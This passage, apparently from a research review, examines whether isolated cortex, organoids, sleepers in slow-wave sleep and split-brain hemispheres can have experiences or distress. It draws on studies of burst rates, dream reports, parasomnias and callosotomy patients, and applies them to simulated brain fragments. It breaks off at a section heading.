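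The difference comes from how a burst starts. Synapses occasionally release a little transmitter even when no neuron has fired. In the slabs, each release raised the voltage of the receiving neuron by about half a millivolt, far too little to make it fire. But sometimes several releases reach one neuron almost at once. A sodium current then amplifies the small rise, the neuron fires, and the activity spreads to its neighbours.

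Any neuron can start a burst, so a larger piece of cortex has more chances to do so. If N is the number of neurons and h(t) is the small chance that a given neuron will have started a burst by time t, the probability that the whole piece is still silent at time t is about:

P(silent until t) = e^(−N · h(t))

Doubling the number of neurons has the same effect as doubling each neuron's chance of starting a burst. Bursts are infrequent and irregular in a small slab, but frequent and regular in a large piece, where some neuron starts a burst almost as soon as the tissue has recovered from the last one. The group used its recordings to estimate the rate of spontaneous releases and predicted the interval between bursts with a fuller version of this equation.

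| Piece of cortex | Estimated neurons | Predicted average interval | Recorded activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slab, 10 by 6 mm | 10 million | 24 seconds | One burst every 10 to 30 seconds |
| Gyrus, 30 by 20 mm | 100 million | 4.9 seconds | Slow oscillation close to the rate in connected cortex |
| 100 square centimetres | 1 billion | About 2 seconds | In connected cortex, a wave every 1.1 to 1.7 seconds |

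The prediction is accurate for the slab and too slow for the gyrus, but it gets the direction of the difference between them right. It also suggests that a simulated patch the size of the largest cortical model described earlier might be silent nearly all the time, if its builders copied the tissue faithfully and added no background drive. That model, of rat cortex, has 4.2 million neurons, fewer than half as many as the slab, and the group calculated that a slab was already close to the smallest piece that would generate bursts at all.

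The cats were anaesthetised with ketamine and xylazine, which produce a slow oscillation throughout the cortex, and the researchers gave more whenever the EEG showed signs of waking. The experiments therefore show how the size of an isolated slab of cortex affects its rhythm, but not that isolation would cause slow waves in an awake animal. The evidence for that comes from hemispherotomy patients.

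### Thin slices and the surrounding fluid

A slice of cortex in a dish can fire spontaneously, depending on the fluid around it. Slices are less than a millimetre thick and contain far fewer neurons than a slab, so they should hardly ever do this, and most were silent in the fluids that laboratories traditionally used. In 2000, Sanchez-Vives and McCormick bathed slices of ferret visual cortex in a fluid whose mix of ions was closer to that of the living brain, and the slices produced a slow oscillation like the one in sleeping animals.

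Size therefore matters only when excitability, or how readily the neurons fire, is held constant. The Quebec group found the same in a computer model of its slabs. When the group doubled the effect of each spontaneous release of neurotransmitter, a small network that had fired rarely and irregularly began to oscillate about once every two seconds.

Colombo and colleagues cite evidence from slabs, slices and thalamic inactivation to support the view that slow waves are the default activity of cortical circuits. This view fits pieces that are large or excitable enough, but the default for a small piece with low excitability is closer to silence. The thalamus may also have its own slow rhythm, since *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential* describes evidence that thalamic cells and networks can produce one in a dish without any cortex.

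### How cortex adjusts to losing its input

Activity in isolated cortex also changes over time. For *The Impact of Cortical Deafferentation on the Neocortical Slow Oscillation* (2014), Lemieux, Chen and colleagues inactivated part of the thalamus in cats and recorded from the cortical areas that receive its input. Slow and fast activity both fell sharply. The slow oscillation began to return after 12 hours and had nearly recovered after 30, but the faster activity had not. In completely isolated slabs of cortex, the slow oscillation persisted for weeks.

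Steriade and colleagues found that destroying the thalamus left the slow oscillation unchanged, which suggested that the cortex did not need the thalamus to produce it. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* explains this result by pointing out that they recorded two days after the damage, by which time the cortex would have compensated.

Simulations by Lemieux and colleagues suggest how the cortex compensates for losing input from the thalamus. When they blocked that input in a model, neurons fell mostly quiet wherever spontaneous transmitter release was rare. Strengthening the excitatory connections within the cortex could restore the oscillation, as could adjusting the potassium leak, but changing several other sodium and potassium currents did not. Living neurons seem to make such adjustments on their own, but a modeller has to include a rule for them in a simulation.

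Bayne and colleagues suggest that slow compensation of this kind might restore enough excitability for isolated cortex to regain some form of consciousness. The cat experiments give this little support, because the compensation restored the rhythm of deep sleep and not the faster activity typical of waking. They do not rule it out, because all the cats whose recovery Lemieux and colleagues followed hour by hour were losing input from the thalamus, and a longer recovery in an unanaesthetised animal could go further.

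Recovery can also end in seizures. *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis* describes an experiment in which researchers cut the white matter beneath an area of cortex in anaesthetised cats, removing much of its input. Three to four hours later, the slow oscillation had fully or partly returned in 30 per cent of the animals. In the other 70 per cent, it periodically turned into seizure-like discharges.

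### Switching off the sleep-like state

Isolated tissue can leave the sleep-like state if something replaces the missing arousal chemicals. In 2012, Hinard and colleagues grew cortical neurons from mice in dishes. The neurons came to fire in bursts separated by pauses, much like the pattern of deep sleep. Adding a mixture of the transmitters active during waking made the firing continuous and irregular, and the bursts and pauses later returned. The stimulated cultures also showed changes in gene activity similar to those in mice kept awake.

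Slices respond similarly. D'Andola and colleagues (2018) added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, to slices of ferret cortex. The slices' slow oscillation gave way to more wake-like activity, and their response to an electrical pulse became more complex. In people, a more complex response to a pulse is one of the best available signs of consciousness.

The chemicals work largely by changing the voltage of the neurons. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* gives a typical voltage of about −70 millivolts for neurons in an isolated slab and between −65 and −55 millivolts for neurons in an awake, connected cortex. Arousal chemicals raise the voltage toward the awake range by reducing the potassium leak.

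Cold has a similar effect on potassium channels. Sheroziya and Timofeev (2015), in *Moderate Cortical Cooling Eliminates Thalamocortical Silent States during Slow Oscillation*, cooled the cortex of mice and found that the silent phases disappeared, even under anaesthesia. The leak is also adjustable in software. *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model* reports that a simulated cortical column without a thalamus showed low, non-rhythmic activity when the leak was small.

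A drug, a lower temperature or a different parameter value can therefore each partly replace the arousal system in switching the firing pattern.

Switching the state does not necessarily bring experience back. The neurons in Hinard's cultures had lost the layers and connections of a cortex and had rewired themselves in a dish. If wake-like firing were enough for experience, adding the right chemicals would make a dish of mouse neurons conscious, which few researchers would accept. More plausibly, the firing pattern is one of several requirements. A whole hemisphere might meet more of the others than a culture does, so the same treatment would be more worrying there. No experiment has tested this in an isolated human hemisphere.

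### Whole brains outside the body

An isolated whole brain keeps its arousal system and the connections between its parts, so it lacks only a body and senses. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments from the 1990s in which researchers removed the brains of guinea pigs and kept them alive by pumping fluid through their blood vessels. The researchers cooled the brains but did not add drugs to block neural activity. Signals still passed through chains of several synapses, and one experiment showed that repeated stimulation could strengthen synapses, a process that many researchers associate with learning. These results show that the circuits worked when stimulated, but not that the brains were awake.

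In the better-known experiment, in 2019, Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to BrainEx, a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Over several hours they restored circulation in small blood vessels and many functions of individual cells, including some spontaneous activity at synapses. They found no EEG signal or other sign of brain-wide activity. They had anaesthetics ready to stop such activity if it appeared.

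Bayne and colleagues point out that the EEG activity might have been missing because the fluid contained a substance that suppresses neural activity. They think that if someone repeated the experiment at normal body temperature without this substance, and organised activity appeared, the question of an island of awareness would arise immediately. BrainEx showed that cells can recover hours after death, but it therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a recovered brain could feel anything.

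A later experiment avoided the problem by never interrupting the circulation for long. In 2023, Shariff and colleagues separated the blood supply of the head from that of the body in anaesthetised pigs and let a computer-controlled pump take over. For several hours, the brain's electrical activity stayed the same or changed only slightly. The brains remained in the skull with their nerves intact, so they lacked the isolation that defines an island of awareness. But the experiment shows that a brain can produce normal electrical activity without the heart supplying its blood. If someone also cut the nerves and withdrew the anaesthetic, there would be good reason to fear that the brain was conscious and perhaps in distress.

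### Organoids and a model of the pain pathway

A brain organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of tissue, grown from stem cells, that develops some features of an embryonic or fetal brain. Its neurons fire, and some organoids have produced complex waves that resemble parts of the EEG of premature babies. In 2020, Bayne and colleagues noted that organoids still lacked blood vessels and the overall layout of a brain.

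They suggest that an organoid might not be conscious because it has never interacted with the outside world, and consciousness might need such a history to develop. That argument would not apply to an emulation traced from an adult brain. In favour of the possibility that an organoid could be conscious, they note that it has grown as a whole, without the disruption that surgery or death causes. They also warn that comparing organoids with human brains can mislead, because an organoid might show a familiar pattern without any experience, or have experiences that depend on a pattern nobody would recognise. The resemblance to premature babies is especially hard to draw conclusions from, because nobody knows when in development experience begins.

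Researchers can also join organoids that represent different parts of the nervous system into an "assembloid". The one most relevant to distress is a model of the human sensory pathway that Kim and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Nature* in 2025. It links four organoids in a row, representing the sensory neurons, spinal cord, thalamus and cortex, which is the route that signals about injury take in a person. When the team exposed the first organoid to a substance that excites pain-sensing neurons, activity travelled along the chain to the last.

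Sergiu Pașca, who led the work, has said that the assembloid does not feel pain because it only transmits signals, which other brain centres have to process before a person experiences pain as unpleasant. The assembloid lacks most of the brain. The distinction between detecting damage and feeling pain is well established. For example, a reflex can pull a hand away from a hot surface before the person feels anything.

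But Pașca's argument covers only the unpleasantness of pain as it arises in an intact adult. It relies on knowing which brain areas make pain unpleasant, and it assumes that no simpler tissue could do the same. A larger assembloid or a partial emulation might include those areas, and then the argument would no longer apply.

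## Experience reported from slow-wave states

Sleeping people produce slow waves and, unlike isolated tissue, can say afterwards whether they experienced anything. Researchers can therefore use sleepers to test how safe it is to infer a lack of experience from a sleep-like EEG. The inference often fails, although estimates of how often vary widely.

### Waking sleepers to ask them

In the 1950s, many researchers came to believe that dreams occurred almost entirely in REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and a wake-like EEG. Stucky (2025), in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, describes an early study in which people reported dreams after 80 per cent of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7 per cent of those from non-REM sleep. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap. When Foulkes later asked people what had been going through their minds, instead of what they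 had been dreaming, they reported experiences after up to 70 per cent of non-REM awakenings.

Many laboratories now use serial awakenings. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) recorded seven people over 44 nights in total and woke them with a computerised sound every 15 to 30 minutes, whatever their sleep stage. After each awakening, the person described an experience, reported one whose content they had forgotten (a "white dream"), or reported no experience.

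The shares of these answers vary widely. Stucky averaged the results of 69 studies published between 2000 and 2024. In *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure*, Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026) woke 44 healthy adults 1,024 times from N2. A survey cited by Colombo and colleagues and *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* both give much higher figures for dreamless awakenings.

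| Source | Stage | Content recalled | Content forgotten | No experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stucky, average of studies | N2 | 53% | 22% | 36% |
| Stucky, average of studies | N3 | 51% | 29% | 21% |
| Michalak and colleagues | N2 | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Survey cited by Colombo and colleagues | N3 | Not given | Not given | About 70% |
| *Evoked Alpha Power* | N2 | Not given | Not given | 58% |
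| *Evoked Alpha Power* | N3 | Not given | Not given | 77% |

Stucky's averages for N2 add up to more than 100 per cent because all 69 studies counted experiences with content, but only 22 also counted the other two answers.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers wake people. In Stucky's analysis, people recalled content about 10 percentage points more often when someone called their name than when an alarm woke them, and in non-REM sleep the gap was about 20 points. Recall was also about 14 points higher at home than in a laboratory, and about 9 points lower in studies that lasted several days. The way people are woken cannot change what they experienced beforehand, so Stucky infers that many people who report nothing have forgotten a dream. Recall also varies between people. In a 1959 study, people who usually remembered their dreams recalled one after 53 per cent of non-REM awakenings,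 compared with 17 per cent for people who seldom did.

The isolated cortex of the children in Milan had a spectral exponent between those of N2 and N3, so it matters whether experience becomes rarer as sleep deepens. *A dream EEG and mentation database* (Wong, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) pooled 2,643 awakenings of 505 people and found that the deeper the non-REM stage, the lower the odds that people described an experience rather than reporting none. Stucky compared N2 with N3, in published averages and in a version of the same database, and found no significant difference in reports. Few studies wake people from N3, so Stucky could have missed a modest effect. But the sleepers in *Thalamic involvement defines distinct slow-wave subtypes in NREM sleep* (Bergamo, Handjaras and colleagues, 2026) had about 36 slow waves a minute in N3 and 7.5 in N2. If each slow wave simply removed a little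 experience, the difference in reports should have been easy to detect.

Some people who report no experience when woken may have been experiencing very little. Michalak and colleagues then asked them whether they had been completely unconscious or had felt a bare sense of being present or of time passing. About half chose the sense of presence, so people reported complete unconsciousness in little more than a tenth of all awakenings. The question may have led some people to claim a feeling they never had. But if the answers are accurate, the most common test for unconsciousness misses the simplest kind of experience, which might also be the kind a fragment is most likely to have. A bare sense of presence need not be unpleasant, and most awakening studies provide little evidence about how often experiences in deep sleep feel bad.

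### Dreaming and dreamless sleep in the same stage

In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of consciousness by comparing moments within a single stage of sleep, some followed by a report of experience and others by a report of none. They recorded 32 people with 256 electrodes and analysed the 20 seconds before each awakening from N2. Comparing waking people with sleeping ones is a poor way to find these signs, because much else changes between the two states.

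When people reported an experience, power between 1 and 4 Hz had been lower in the parietal and occipital cortex, an area at the back of the brain that the team calls the "posterior hot zone". Other parts of the cortex could have strong slow waves at the same time. A second experiment, with seven trained people and 815 awakenings from several sleep stages, confirmed the result, and the difference appeared in the same area during REM sleep.

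The team then tried to predict reports. A computer monitored the hot zone in seven new sleepers and woke them when activity there crossed a threshold. It correctly predicted an experience in 33 of 36 cases and no experience in 21 of 26. Sleepers therefore reported an experience about one time in five when strong slow waves over the hot zone had led the computer to predict none.

*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, a commentary on this work, objects that a person who reports no dream may have had one and forgotten it. The comparison would then reveal the brain activity that precedes remembering a dream, which might differ from the activity that produces one. Siclari and colleagues can partly answer this with white dreams, in which sleepers remember having an experience but not its content. White dreams also followed reduced slow activity in the hot zone, so the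 hot zone is unlikely to matter only for recalling details. But someone who forgot even having the experience would answer "nothing", and no analysis of reports can identify such cases.

Other evidence on the EEG signs of dreaming is mixed. Stucky cites a review in which only about half the studies found a link between slow activity and dreaming. He also cites an experiment in which a separate team of analysts could not predict dreams from the EEG better than chance. Wong and colleagues, with far more data, could predict reports of experience from the EEG in both REM and non-REM sleep. A real but imperfect association between the EEG and dreaming would explain these results.

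In the three Milan children whose frontal lobe stayed connected, the isolated area included the posterior hot zone on that side, and its activity slowed much as it did in the hemispheres that were isolated whole. That counts against lasting wake-like activity there, but it doesn't exclude brief episodes. The changes before a dream report can appear in the last 20 seconds of sleep, and Colombo and colleagues averaged several minutes of recording, which could hide such a short period of local activation.

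### Two types of slow wave

Slow waves also differ among themselves. Bernardi, Siclari and colleagues (2018), in *Local and Widespread Slow Waves in Stable NREM Sleep*, describe two types, which earlier work had first separated in people falling asleep:

- Type I waves are large and steep and spread across much of the cortex. They resemble K-complexes, and a burst of fast activity often follows them. Researchers attribute them to surges of input from the brainstem and thalamus, and they tend to precede reports of dreams.
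- Type II waves are smaller and shallower and stay in a limited area. They become relatively more common as sleep deepens, and no fast activity follows them. Researchers think that the cortex generates them itself, and they tend to precede reports of no experience.

Brain scans support the difference in origin. Bergamo and colleagues recorded EEG and fMRI together in 12 sleeping adults and sorted 62,694 slow waves by computer into two groups, based on the response of the thalamus. The waves in one group were larger and better synchronised, and came with an early rise in thalamic activity. They were also more often K-complexes or accompanied by spindles. The waves in the other group were smaller and came with an initial fall in the thalamic signal. However, changes in blood vessels contributed to some of the responses, so the scans are only indirect evidence of what set off each wave.

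*Dreaming in NREM sleep* (Siclari, Bernardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in 14 people, the slow waves before dream reports were fewer, smaller and less steep than those before reports of no experience, especially in central and posterior areas. A small slow wave is therefore not in itself a sign of unconsciousness. Before dream reports, a minority of waves at the front of the brain were still large and steep. Dreamless sleep seems to be associated more with many slow waves over the back of the brain and few signs of arousal than with waves of any particular size.

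The small, spindle-free waves in isolated human cortex resemble type II waves, and no surge from the brainstem or thalamus can have triggered them. Colombo and colleagues call them "consistent with" type II and want confirmation from recordings with many more electrodes, which could show how steeply each wave rises and how far it spreads. The waves' long duration fits type II less well, because the small waves in Bergamo's study were briefer than the large ones. The loss of the thalamus could explain the long duration, but then isolated cortex would be producing a kind of wave that sleepers do not have, and nobody has woken a person from that state to ask what they experienced.

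The anatomical argument is stronger than the argument from wave shape. If type I waves need subcortical input, completely isolated cortex cannot produce them. Whether it then lacks experience depends on what the arousal surge does. If the surge helps create the dream, isolated cortex lacks something that experience in deep sleep needs. If it only helps the sleeper remember the dream, its absence would make reports rarer without affecting experience. The 2018 study supports a role in memory, since the steep frontal waves preceded successful recall of content. Its results also suggest that slow waves in posterior and central areas reduce the brain's ability to generate experience. If both are right, a permanently isolated hemisphere would be less likely to have experiences because of its many slow waves, and the absence of surges would add little evidence.

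### Fear during deep sleep

Non-REM parasomnias, such as sleepwalking and sleep terrors, are probably the closest thing to distress in a slow-wave state that people can report afterwards. A person partly wakes from non-REM sleep and may sit up, talk, search the room or scream, while some of the brain still shows sleep-like activity. The episodes often look frightening, and researchers long regarded them as automatic behaviour without experience.

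Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded 22 adults with non-REM parasomnias during a normal night and again during the day after 25 hours without sleep. In the second session, they played sounds to provoke episodes. Three experts agreed on 75 episodes, of which 69 began in N3. Half lasted less than 22 seconds. The team questioned patients immediately after 57 of the episodes.

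Patients described an experience after 56 per cent of these episodes, remembered having had one but not its content after 25 per cent, and reported none after 19 per cent. Many of their accounts involved averting some danger. One patient had to find her baby daughter, who had fallen off the bed, and another had the impression that a piece of furniture was coming down from the ceiling. In an earlier study of sleep terrors, people reported vivid experiences after 58 per cent of episodes and vague ones after 7 per cent.

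The experimenters' sounds probably did not create most of this content. Only two of the 18 experiences that patients described after a provoked episode contained a possible reference to the sound, and spontaneous episodes were just as likely to involve an experience.

A frightened face was a less reliable guide. The raters saw fear in 17 of the 75 episodes, including four of the 11 after which patients reported no experience. One man sat up with a frightened expression and later said that he had only turned over in bed. He may have felt terror and forgotten it, or his brain may have produced the expression without feeling. The same doubt would apply to a simulated brainstem that sent the motor commands for a scream.

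These cases show that people can feel fear during episodes that begin in the deepest stage of sleep, but not that cortex in slow waves produces the fear. The posterior cortex had less slow activity and more fast activity before episodes with a reported experience than before episodes without one. The difference appeared in the 20 seconds before the patient moved, which suggests that some experiences began before the visible awakening. Electrodes inside the brains of sleepwalkers have also recorded local wake-like activity, which fits this pattern. The fear might therefore depend on patches of cortex that had left the sleep-like state.

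### What a frightened sleeper has that a fragment lacks

A person in a sleep terror has a working arousal system, and Cataldi and colleagues suggest that a surge from it starts the episode, either spontaneously or in response to a noise. Most episodes began with a sudden movement, open eyes and a look of surprise or puzzlement, whether or not the patient later reported an experience. A disconnected hemisphere cannot receive such a surge, so it lacks the most likely trigger for a similar episode.

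It is less clear that fear needs the surge once the cortex is active. When patients' behaviour matched the experience they described, a large type I wave usually came just before they moved. When the two did not match, the team found signs of activation at the back of the brain but no such wave. This hints that experience can occur without a strong surge at that moment. But the groups were small, and every patient still had an arousal system that could have contributed in ways the EEG did not detect.

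The role of the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and memory, is also uncertain. Patients who remembered what they had experienced had shown more activation before the episode in a part of the right temporal lobe that includes the amygdala, which is involved in fear, and the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. But they were compared with people who had forgotten the content of their experience, so the difference relates more directly to memory than to fear. Scalp electrodes also give only a rough location for activity that deep in the brain.

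A simulated patch of visual cortex would contain none of these structures. A hemisphere might contain the amygdala and hippocampus, depending on where its builders or surgeons drew the boundary. If modellers then added an artificial arousal system that fired in occasional surges, they would supply the most likely missing trigger, and sleep terrors would be a much closer comparison.

### Slow waves in awake and sedated people

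Angelman syndrome is the clearest exception to the link between slow waves and unconsciousness. People with this condition can have strong delta rhythms (below 4 Hz) while awake, according to research by Frohlich and colleagues, cited by Colombo and colleagues.

The syndrome is a limited guide to isolated cortex because it affects a brain that still has its arousal system, senses and long-range connections. The underlying neural activity may also differ from that of sleep, since a large delta wave on the scalp does not prove that neurons are falling silent together, as they do in OFF-periods. If they keep firing and exchanging signals, the syndrome is not evidence against the theory that OFF-periods prevent experience. The evidence for OFF-periods in isolated cortex comes mostly from animals and from patients with partly connected tissue, so scalp recordings alone leave the same ambiguity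 there.

Deep sedation is another state in which experience can survive strong slow activity. Some people recall experiences afterwards, and Stucky cites observations that these experiences do not correlate with the depth of anaesthesia. Wong and colleagues note that patients who were aware during surgery often describe the awareness as dreaming. The timing of these experiences is hard to establish, because a patient might have dreamt while the drug was wearing off, when the EEG was already changing. Sedatives can also erase memories of what happened earlier. Recall can therefore overstate or understate how much people experience under the deepest sedation.

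### How far slow waves lower the probability

People who are awake almost always report an experience. When people are woken from deep sleep (N3), between about 23 and 79 per cent report at least some experience, depending on the source. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that deep sleep reduces the chance of a reported experience to roughly between a quarter and four fifths of its waking level.

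Applying that range to a fragment also requires an assumption about whether it could be conscious. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that an isolated hemisphere would have experiences if its activity were wake-like. If slow waves affected it as they affect a sleeper, the chance that it was having an experience at any given moment would fall to between 12 and 40 per cent. Most people would start from a far lower figure for a small patch of cortex, and slow waves would reduce it further.

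The true effect could lie outside this range. Sleepers may experience more than they report, because they forget dreams and overlook feelings of presence. But they also receive surges of arousal and periods of local activation that an isolated hemisphere may never have, so comparing it to the average moment of deep sleep could overestimate what it experiences. Nobody knows which of these opposing errors is larger.

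A sleeper spends only part of the night in N3, whereas isolated cortex can keep producing slow waves for years. The total amount of experience could be considerable if experience occurred in even a small share of that time, or zero if experience in deep sleep depends on surges of arousal that never reach the isolated cortex.

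## Split brains and single hemispheres

Split-brain patients have had a callosotomy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Both hemispheres stay awake but can no longer exchange signals directly. Each can still respond to tests, unlike a hemisphere isolated by hemispherotomy, so these patients are the best evidence on whether dividing a brain also divides the experience in it.

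### What the cut leaves in place

After a callosotomy, each hemisphere keeps its connections to the thalamus and brainstem. It still receives sensory signals and controls part of the body, mainly the opposite side. In some patients, surgeons also cut the anterior commissure and other small connections between the hemispheres, but the structures below the cortex stay intact.

The arousal system can therefore still wake both hemispheres. In *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation of Sleep Slow Waves*, Avvenuti, Handjaras and colleagues (2020) recorded five callosotomy patients overnight with 256 electrodes. Slow waves crossed from one hemisphere to the other less often than in 24 healthy people, but the share that started on each side was about the same. Losing the corpus callosum changes how slow waves travel during sleep, but it does not put either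 hemisphere into a permanent sleep-like state.

Evidence from split-brain patients therefore applies to an emulated hemisphere with a brainstem and a thalamus, but much less to one made of cortex alone, which is more like the disconnected hemispheres of the children in Milan.

### Testing one hemisphere at a time

The first callosotomies, around 1940, seemed to have almost no mental effects. Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, quotes a neurophysiologist's joke that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. She thinks the surgeon probably left part of the structure uncut. The examiners also had no way to give information to only one hemisphere.

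Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga developed such methods at Caltech in the 1960s. A typical visual test has four steps:

1. The patient looks at a dot in the middle of a screen.
2. A picture appears to the left of the dot for between a tenth and a seventh of a second, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere.
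3. The experimenter asks what the patient saw. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and the patient says that there was nothing.
4. The patient feels or looks through several objects and picks out the right one with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls.

When the picture appears to the right of the dot, the patient names it easily. In one demonstration, the word "Texas" appeared on the left, and a patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand but could not explain why he had drawn it.

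Animal experiments showed a similar division without relying on speech. Sperry (1977), in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness*, describes an experiment in which split-brain monkeys looked at two panels through polarising filters, so that each hemisphere saw a different pattern in the same place. The same rewarded choices could teach one hemisphere to pick circles and avoid crosses, and the other to do the opposite.

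Sperry concluded that split-brain surgery produces "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium". He accepted that nobody could prove this, and based his conclusion on what the right hemisphere could do. In two patients, its understanding of single spoken words was at the level of an 11-year-old and a 16-year-old, only two years behind the left hemisphere on the same test. Patients also sometimes shook their heads in disgust or looked irritated after giving a wrong answer aloud, when only the right hemisphere had the information to know it was wrong.

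That irritation, if anyone felt it, is a mild form of distress. A facial expression alone is weak evidence, as with the sleepers who looked frightened but reported nothing. But this expression fitted a mistake that the right hemisphere could have detected, and other tests showed that that hemisphere could understand speech.

### A right hemisphere that could spell

Most right hemispheres cannot answer open questions. An exception was the right hemisphere of P.S., a boy whose surgeons cut his entire corpus callosum in January 1976. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that it could not produce speech but could spell words with Scrabble letters.

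The examiner asked a question aloud with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and then flashed the missing words ("are you?") to the left of the dot. P.S. could not name the words, which indicated that his left hemisphere had not received them. He then spelled an answer, mostly with his left hand. He gave his name as "Paul", his favourite girl as "Liz" and his mood as "good". When asked what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", although he often said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

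The answer about the job is the most informative. The left hemisphere could have guessed some of the missing words and supplied an answer that both hemispheres would have given, but it had less obvious reason to spell out an ambition that contradicted what P.S. usually said.

LeDoux and colleagues also asked P.S. to point to a number showing how good or bad a word seemed to him. In the first session, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's, as if it were in a worse mood. In a second session about a month later, with different words and a different scale, the hemispheres gave identical ratings to 12 of 16 words.

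These results suggest that two hemispheres with the same past can evaluate the same thing differently, and that one may find it more unpleasant. However, LeDoux and colleagues warn that P.S.'s case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. He had seizures from the left temporal region at about age two, which may have led his right hemisphere to take on more language than usual.

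They also suggest that rich language may be necessary for a richer mental life, because other patients' right hemispheres had shown neither. Sperry drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar patients in the same year. An examiner can learn less from a hemisphere that cannot spell, but that does not mean the hemisphere feels less. Pain and fear also probably don't depend on language, since infants appear to have them before they can speak.

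### Feelings that cross without their cause

According to Sperry, emotions are an exception to the separation between the hemispheres. A patient who could not say what the right hemisphere had seen might still feel the emotion that the sight aroused. Gazzaniga describes a well-known case in which the right hemisphere of a patient called V.P. saw a film of one person throwing another into a fire. She said she had seen little more than a flash, but she felt scared and jumpy. She wondered whether the room or the experimenter was making her nervous.

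Sperry thought that emotions spread through the brainstem, and *An information integration theory of consciousness* also attributes shared emotional arousal to inputs from below the cortex. The body could provide another route, because both hemispheres can receive signals from a pounding heart or tense muscles. In patients who keep their anterior commissure, which connects the temporal lobes, those fibres could also contribute. V.P.'s left hemisphere might have received a vague impression of the film, so the case does not prove that fear crossed without any information about its cause.

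Pain may spread in a similar way. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) cites a brain-scanning study in which painful stimulation of one hand activated a touch-processing area in both hemispheres of callosotomy patients. This shows that a pain signal can reach both hemispheres after the corpus callosum is cut, but not that both hemispheres were in pain.

P.S. provides a less certain example. He was calm and pleasant on the day his hemispheres agreed in their ratings, and hyperactive and aggressive on the day they disagreed. LeDoux and colleagues suggest that each hemisphere could detect the other's emotions and that the conflict made him anxious. But they had only two days to compare, and his mood could equally have caused the disagreement.

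If two emulated hemispheres share a simulated brainstem, frightening input to one could frighten both. The other hemisphere would have no access to the cause of its fear, so it might give a wrong explanation if questioned.

### Divided sight and unified responses

In the classic account, a split-brain patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand. *Split brain* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged this with extensive tests of two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neither could compare pictures in opposite halves of the visual field, so their vision was divided in the usual way. Yet with either hand or in speech, they could report that something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and could tell what it was, where it was and how it was oriented well above chance. The same was true when they said they were confident,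 which the team took as a sign of conscious perception.

Performance depended on where the picture appeared. One patient was better at matching pictures when they were on the left and better at matching them to words when they were on the right, whichever way he responded. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception but left one conscious perceiver.

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offer three other explanations:

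- Pathways below the cortex may carry crude information between the hemispheres, such as an object's location.
- Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, at least for simple pointing.
- The hemispheres may use cross-cueing, in which one produces a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect and interpret.

In a 1971 experiment, L.B., whose hemispheres could not communicate directly, could still correctly name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". The delay showed that his left hemisphere had not simply seen the number.

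Because each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, a drawing can also give a false impression of unity. When the words "bow" and "arrow" appeared on opposite sides, another patient, J.W., drew a bow and arrow with his left hand, as if he had combined them. When the words were "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog. Each hemisphere had apparently contributed its own word, and nothing in the drawing showed that either had thought of a hot dog.

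Pinto's team replied that hand responses were no slower when information had to cross between the hemispheres, which is hard to reconcile with cross-cueing. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had practised for many years and that Pinto's team had not reported reaction times for spoken answers. Pinto's team reports recognition of identity across the whole visual field, while Volz and colleagues say the same results show that information about location crossed between the hemispheres but information about identity did not.

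De Haan and colleagues, who come from both sides of this dispute, agree that the evidence cannot settle whether there are one or two conscious agents. They point out that early patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant they saw something they could not identify or name. But the unified responses do not establish a unified mind either, since two agents sharing a body could learn to coordinate.

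Newer patients have also shown the classic pattern. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested three adults with a completely cut corpus callosum. One of them, T.J., correctly indicated where the examiner had touched her hand in 26 of 26 trials when she used the same hand, but in only 4 of 30 when she had to point to the matching place on the other hand. When the examiner put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

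The touch test showed that T.J.'s left hand had normal sensation, despite her denial. A person with a divided brain may therefore sincerely deny a feeling, such as distress, that the other hemisphere has. If an emulated left hemisphere reported that it was comfortable, the report would not show whether an emulated right hemisphere was too.

Time since surgery may partly explain the difference between these patients and Pinto's. Bekir and colleagues tested theirs 6 to 34 months after surgery, whereas Pinto's patients had been operated on decades earlier. Discover reports that Pinto's team raised the possibility that the patients had developed new ways to integrate information. If so, a brain might contain two subjects soon after surgery and something closer to one many years later.

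### How little connection is enough

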